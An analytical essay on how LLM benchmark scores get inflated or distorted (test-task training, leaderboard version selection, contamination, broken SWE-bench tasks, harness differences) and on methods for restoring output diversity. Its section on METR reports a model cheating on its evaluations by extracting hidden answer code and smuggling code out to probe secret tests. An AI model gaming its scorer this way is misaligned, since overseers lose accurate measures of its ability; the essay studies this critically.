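In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study what happens when developers use their knowledge of a test to shape training. The researchers don't regard this as cheating. From late 2023, technical reports began to mention this practice even for base models. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mix partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

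The researchers compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

where C is the computing power used in pretraining, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same computing power. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

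They then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

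To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of only the older models on the same data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. After both groups received further training on the task, the difference again nearly disappeared.

Another experiment helps to rule out memorised questions as the explanation. On ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the software usually checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared on the same questions. A model that had memorised the answers should have had some advantage in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at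 multiple choice.

Newer models may still have been better overall, because the comparison holds computing power fixed and newer models often used more of it. In the mathematics result, training on 600,000 examples taught more than a format, so the older models may have caught up by learning school mathematics that the newer models already knew. If so, the newer models' lead on GSM8K reflected a real skill, but it wasn't evidence that they were better at anything else.

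### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of assistants, uses prompts written by its users instead of a fixed set of questions. A user submits a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, the same kind of model that RLHF uses to relate reward gaps to preferences.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models.

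The inflation from this kind of selection is easiest to calculate if all 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating equals the true rating plus a random error. If Φ(t) is the chance that one error is below t standard errors, the chance that all 27 are below t standard errors is Φ(t)²⁷. This chance reaches 50% when t is about 1.95, and the largest error averages 2.0 standard errors. The highest measured rating is therefore about two standard errors too high on average.

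Cohere's test models had 95% intervals of roughly 21 points on either side, so s was about 11 rating points. With errors of that size, the average inflation would be:

| Equally good versions tested | Inflation in standard errors | Inflation in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

On the usual rating scale, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of votes, an advantage few users would notice. A lead that small can still change a model's rank. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. The 17-point difference is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

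Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best is real. Suppose that the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 11. The measured ratings will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23, so the version with the highest measured rating will lead the average by about 46 points. On average, 35 of those points will reflect a better model and 11 will be due to luck. Singh and colleagues also assume in their simulations that versions differ, though they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Still, the practice is unfair to developers who don't have the same option.

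Some companies also had more chances to learn what the site's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. The prompts are partly predictable, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To estimate what such data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model with SFT, varying the share of examples from the Arena. They tested them against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge:

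| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The flat MMLU scores are weak evidence of the overfitting that Singh and colleagues infer from them, because answering chat requests well is a different skill from answering multiple-choice questions. A better check would use new chat requests from people who don't use the Arena. If the model trained on Arena data also won on those requests, it would have learned something more general than Arena users' tastes.

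### Tuning for voters and the variety of style

If many developers tune their models to please the same voters, their models' answers could become more alike. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. The concern is reasonable, but this warning alone doesn't show that different models' answers have become more alike.

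In the controlled experiments on summaries, the AI judge did not discourage sameness. This offers some indirect support for the idea that leaderboard tuning caused the sameness of released assistants, but the experiments don't show that it did.

Singh and colleagues' three models would be a good way to test whether training on Arena data reduces output diversity. A researcher could sample many answers to each prompt from all three and compare their wording, structure and ideas. If variety fell as the share of Arena data rose, while answer length and quality stayed similar, the choice of data would be the likely reason. To test whether different developers' models converge, the researcher would need to repeat the training from several base models and see whether their styles became more alike.

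### When the model exploits the scorer

Models can often exploit flaws in the programs that score computer tasks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

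METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The result depends on how METR counts the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
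|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task anyway. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and it would also bias the estimate if the model cheated most often on tasks it couldn't solve.

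METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks could encourage this behaviour, because a trick that passes the check earns the same reward as an honest solution. But METR's test doesn't show what caused the behaviour, and METR notes that the instructions given to the model can also affect how often it cheats.

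### Seen problems and faulty tests

The two SWE-bench audits show that a benchmark can overstate and understate a model's ability at the same time. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real problem already fixed in a public software project. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass a set of hidden tests.

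OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were missing from the task description. The other seven had various other faults.

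One task was to make a program use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. A correct solution that used another name would therefore fail.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if they were impossible and all the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

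The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns, while a judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini gave the exact change for one task when the prompt contained only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples of strong contamination, but not the share of the 500 tasks affected, so we can't tell from the audit how much contamination raised any model's score.

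Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two also interact. When a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where one working from the description fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned `edit_only`, a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't, and roughly identified the release that had introduced it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, more than the six-month improvement in the best score. GPT-5.2 may not have solved all of them from memory, but the benchmark may have rewarded recall as much as programming near the top of the ranking.

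OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while software engineers, in a separate review, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

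Here too, strict tests and incomplete descriptions cause correct work to fail, while tests with low coverage, which check only part of the requested feature, let incomplete work pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low coverage was the main fault in about 69 of the broken tasks. At least 36 of the passes therefore came from tasks with some other main fault, where the model may have guessed, remembered or looked up what the tests required. The agent review's figures give a minimum of 26. Some of the tasks may also have been less broken than the reviewers thought.

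Some second-hand evidence suggests that models look up answers during benchmark tests. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which sells programming tools and its own coding model, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of them, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked these sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

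If those figures are right, about 55 points of the original score involved retrieval, but blocking it lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could evidently solve most of the same problems without looking up the fix. METR faced a different form of the same difficulty, since finding that a model took a shortcut doesn't show that it needed one.

### The software around the model

A score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need, so it is not simply the percentage of games solved.

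In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published two results for the same model on the same semi-private games. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, has a Standard harness that treats all models alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. Its Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for the model. For Astra, these preserve its private reasoning between actions and compress long histories. The scores for four levels of reasoning effort were:

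| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort barely affected the score with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels. In that harness, the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

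OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the official software understated its models' ability. That software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but these settings match how its products run, and ARC Prize later tested Astra with the same kind of features.

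Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone choosing a product may care most about what the model can do with its normal software, while someone comparing models from several companies needs the same conditions for each. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly mixed the two by setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

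The Standard harness removes information that the model would normally have, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is not the kind of brittleness where a model changes its answer when a question is reworded. But the difference does show that small changes in a score are hard to interpret unless the developer has described the software as well as the model.

### Gains that memorisation can't explain

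Models have improved greatly on problems they could not have memorised, even though scores can be inflated in all these ways. ARC Prize keeps its semi-private games off the public site. On the official test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Changing the software or choosing a version that scored well by luck could explain only a small part of that increase.

ARC Prize also compared Astra's play with that of about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept short notes on where objects were and the rules of each game, then planned several moves ahead. The notes suggest that it was working out each new game rather than relying on memorised ones.

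Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Anyone can play the 25 public games, and a developer could build thousands more like them for training. ARC Prize describes the games as narrow in scope and format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and says the result doesn't make Astra a general intelligence. The gain is good evidence of robustness to new items within a kind of task, but weaker evidence of robustness to a new domain.

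Models have improved greatly on SWE-bench Pro, even after allowing for its broken tasks. A model that scores 23.3% passes about 170 tasks, so it solved at most 35% of the 482 that the engineers considered sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587. Even if it passed all 249 broken tasks, it solved 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. The success rate on sound tasks therefore at least doubled in eight months. Contamination and retrieval may have contributed, although in its February tests OpenAI found that contamination was rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

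Research mathematics provides another kind of evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. These are the developer's own claims, but if the proofs are correct, the models can't have memorised them, because nobody had published a solution.

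Successes of this kind show how difficult a problem a model can solve, but not how consistently it answers correctly. As with a high pass@k, one correct proof may follow many failed attempts, and a model that can solve a new and difficult problem may still fail an easy one that contains a typo.

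## Attempts to restore diversity

Attempts to restore diversity also provide evidence about what reduced it. If changing one part of a model's training or prompt makes its answers more varied, that part may have contributed to the lack of diversity. This evidence is imperfect, because a change can compensate for a problem that began elsewhere.

### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest remedy changes only the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, attributes mode collapse partly to raters' preference for typical text. Its system prompt requests five responses instead of one, each with a numeric probability, and tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. A variant accepts only responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10, and lowering the threshold makes the answers more varied.

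"Verbalized Sampling" argues that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. When asked for a joke about coffee, it would give one familiar joke, but when asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it would give a plausible spread of jokes, which should resemble what it learned in pretraining. In one test, direct requests for a US state repeatedly produced states such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to state probabilities for the states, its figures were close to how often the names appear in a large collection of pretraining text.

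On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests for the same total number of responses. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. Quality fell when the model had to write too many candidates in one reply, so the method limits each reply to a few.

The probabilities may not be what helps. When a model writes five jokes in one reply, the earlier jokes are part of its input and it can avoid repeating them, which is impossible across separate requests. Zhang and colleagues report that their method also beat a plain list, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little difference. It asked simple questions that have many answers and measured the percentage of those answers that a model covered. These are the results for up to 100 answers:

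| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, in the user's prompt | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| List with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| Plain list, in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt (the original method) | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities raised coverage in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in the other. In most cases, the position of the instruction had a larger effect. These results don't refute the findings on creative writing, because covering a list of known answers is a different task from writing varied jokes. But they suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking for a list.

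### What a narrowed model can still describe

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, then asked it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B but never mixed the two answers. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

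They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Across five such tasks, the eight prompts that requested one answer per call had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, including those that named the model's bias or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for a list of examples and asking for probabilities both gave an error of 0.03, so here too a list worked as well without probabilities.

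Describing a distribution is usually harder than in these tasks, where the prompt already contains the percentages. In a test on 100 opinion survey questions, the model had to supply the distribution itself. Researchers usually simulate a survey by describing a different person in each prompt and counting the answers. With 100 simulated people per question, this method had an error of 0.46 against the real results, while a single request for the distribution had an error of 0.22. GPT-4o may have partly memorised published surveys, but it still had information about the range of opinion that its individual answers did not reflect.

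This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the Olmo 3 study. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing how people use a finished model. But the only such change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, and they never asked it for varied answers. Prompts that ask for variety can increase it considerably, as *Verbalized Sampling* and Schaeffer and colleagues' poet prompt show.

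Training seems to change how a model answers ordinary requests without erasing most of the alternatives, as the chat-template results also suggested. Some of the loss may be permanent, since even the best prompts in *Verbalized Sampling* did not restore all of the base model's diversity. Users who don't know to ask for variety will keep getting narrow answers.

Jang and colleagues also tested the role of training more directly, by scaling the change that it makes to a model's weights:

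weights = base weights + α · (tuned weights − base weights)

The factor α scales the weight change from tuning, so α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 the tuned one. For OLMo 2 and its SFT version, the sampling error rose from 0.24 at α = 0 to 0.32 at α = 1, and to 0.41 at α = 1.25, which exaggerates the change. The prompt stayed the same, so the weights must be responsible. Undoing the change restores the base model's sampling, but it also removes the training that made the model an assistant.

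### Adding variety to the objective

Slocum and colleagues changed the objective of preference training. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate strengths, so that training maximises

average reward + α · entropy(π) − β · cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

If α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. Otherwise the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer answer A. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give answer A 98% of the time if α is 0.1, 88% if α is 0.2, and 60% if α is 1, which matches the share of raters who prefer it.

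Raising α works like raising the temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on every token, so the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the text. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsense token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 100-token story contains at least one rises from 10% to 63%.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO and with their own method, then asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. Both DPO stories they print are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the two stories broke down into fragments of code. With their own method and α set to twice β, the names and relatives varied and the text stayed readable. They also report better results from repeated attempts at hard mathematics problems, and better calibration.

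They found that quality fell when α was large, so they stopped well short of matching the raters' proportions. They suspect the cause is rating errors, which a sharper model filters out. Another possible reason is that raising α in the formula also weakens the reference model's influence. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a garbled response that is ten billion times less likely than a sensible one under the reference model would be only ten times less likely under the trained model, unless the reward model also penalised it.

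The experiment shows that a developer can get more diverse output from the same preference data by changing the training objective. It is weaker evidence that the KL penalty caused the loss of diversity, because an entropy bonus would increase diversity whatever the cause.

Another approach is to reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, a method that samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes match, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so one with a quality score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A unique joke with a quality score of 0.7 gets a higher reward because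 it differs from all three others and keeps its full score.

The table compares DARLING with GRPO, which used the same training prompts but rewarded only quality. The distinct answers come from NoveltyBench, a test that counts how many of a model's answers to a prompt differ in meaning:

| Model | Wins on AlpacaEval | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| After GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
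| After DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| After GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| After DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Reinforcement learning made the 8B model's answers much less diverse when the reward ignored diversity, but didn't reduce their diversity when the reward included it, as in DARLING. Answer quality was also higher with DARLING, perhaps because a model that tries more kinds of answer finds better ones. So neither reinforcement learning nor improving answer quality necessarily reduces diversity.

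The size of the gain in variety is less certain. DARLING's classifier learned from the same human-labelled data as NoveltyBench's, so the training optimised for something close to what the benchmark measures. Some of the new variety is also unwelcome. In one prompt, the user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and adds that they don't need to hear the reasoning. The 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but justified every choice at length. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ, although the user had said that reasons weren't needed.

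*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of gaming. It trained Qwen3-8B to answer each prompt under six numbered roles, using system prompts such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold set by the original model's answers to that prompt. Penalties discourage long answers and switches to another language, which can make answers look more different without improving them. In 100 requests for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original named 18. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 points. If the prompt names no role, the model gives one ordinary answer, so users can choose when they want variety.

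Rewards for unusual wording restore less diversity. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave the model a bonus when it both chose a token other than the most likely one and reached an internal state that a small network had failed to predict. They tested this on Reddit summaries, the task on which Kirk and colleagues had found the clearest loss of diversity. Going by their published scores for four models, the bonus restored 8% to 51% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, measured by distinct n-grams, but only 6% to 18% of the variety in meaning. The reward model's scores were at least as high as with ordinary RLHF.

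### Giving raters more to choose from

Raters can only express preferences among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot responses they preferred. Within each country, people differed widely over traditional and secular values, and over whether to put security or self-expression first. But almost all the English answers from 21 leading models were secular and favoured self-expression.

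Developers usually collect preferences by sampling a few candidate responses independently. When the researchers sampled four responses this way, an average of 15% of sets included one with traditional values. When they asked a model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" in one reply, that share rose to 60%. For responses that put security first, the share rose from 30% to 53%.

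The researchers then tried to steer models towards each of these values, using SFT, DPO, GRPO and prompts. Every method struggled when the candidate responses came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, but did much better when they came from a single model asked for diverse values. This is good evidence that uniform candidates limit what models can learn from preference training, whichever algorithm the developer uses. The researchers have used this prompting technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

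However, steering a model towards one set of values is different from making its answers varied. A single model trained on choices from everybody would still amplify the majority's choices.

Base models are another source of varied candidates. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) have an assistant rewrite a base model's answers, filter them for safety and quality, and build DPO pairs that favour the ones that add something new. DPO narrowed the outputs of Olmo 3's Instruct line, but here it is meant to restore variety, so the choice of pairs matters.

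### Aiming for a human level of variety

Most of these remedies treat more variety as better. Skobelev and colleagues instead aimed to match the variety found in human responses. SFT on human-written programs brought the models closer to that level, raising variety in the two Gemma models, which had started below it, and lowering it in the two Qwen models, which had started above it.

In the survey experiments, after SFT on more than about 3,000 answers, the chance that two answers matched was typically within 10% of the human level for every model. With less data, SFT could reduce diversity. Qwen3.5-2B started near the human level, but early in training its answers to one survey matched 2.2 times as often as people's did.

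Training on a small sample can make a model's answers more alike than people's, even if the sample is unbiased. Suppose half of a population answers yes to a yes-or-no question, so two random people agree 50% of the time. One model trained on a small sample might learn a 60% probability of yes, and another might learn 40%. They are right on average, but two answers from either model agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. In this example, an error in either direction makes the answers more alike. A model that starts out too varied may stay that way, because its initial errors can outweigh this effect.

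Chen, Liu and Meng, in *SED-SFT*, instead blame the standard SFT loss, which they say often induces mode collapse, and change it to preserve diversity. Skobelev and colleagues' results are evidence against the loss being the root cause, since ordinary SFT fixed the collapse once it had enough suitable data. Such data is hard to get outside surveys and programming exercises. For most requests, developers don't have many human responses to the same prompt, and to collect them they would first have to decide which people the model should resemble.

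### Sameness that the scores miss

Nearly all of these gains were measured by differences in wording, embeddings or meaning. Sixteen stories with different characters, settings and subjects would score as varied on these measures even if every story moved from grief to consolation.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examined the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening. Diversity in both collapsed even in models trained with methods designed to preserve it. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

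That would be hard to fix with a reward that multiplies quality by diversity. If the reward model favours consoling endings, a story needs one to earn a high quality score, and the diversity reward then encourages variation in everything else. The two printed stories from Soft Preference Learning are a very small example of something similar. The names and relatives changed, but both stories still open with the doctor's name and put a sick relative in hospital, although the prompt asked for neither.

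*Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that researchers should specify which properties of a story are worth preserving, and proposes measures of theme, emotion and style. Such measures would reveal some hidden failures, but they would also give developers new scores to optimise, with the same risk that models vary only what the scores measure.

### Whether the remedies affect robustness

A few of these studies tested their models on unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues tested DARLING on competition problems released at about the same time as their base models, to limit contamination, and it beat ordinary GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Sun and colleagues' models scored higher than ordinary RLHF models on MT-Bench, which differs from their training tasks. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026), which changed the penalty used in RLVR, also included tests on tasks outside the training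 domain. So restoring diversity doesn't seem to make models worse on new problems.

None of these studies seems to have tested models on reworded questions that have the same answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* and *Verbalized Sampling* both report that accuracy on standard questions held up or improved. Rewarding a model for varied answers could plausibly make it less consistent at arithmetic as well as more inventive in its jokes. Running *Brittlebench* on the GRPO and DARLING versions of the same model would be an easy way to test this.

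For surveys that need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues shuffle the answer options and vary the phrasing of the question between calls. This cut the error against real survey results by 21%. The remedy depends on brittleness, since it works because GPT-4o's choice changes with details that should make no difference. If a model ignored those details, shuffling and rephrasing would add no variety to its answers.
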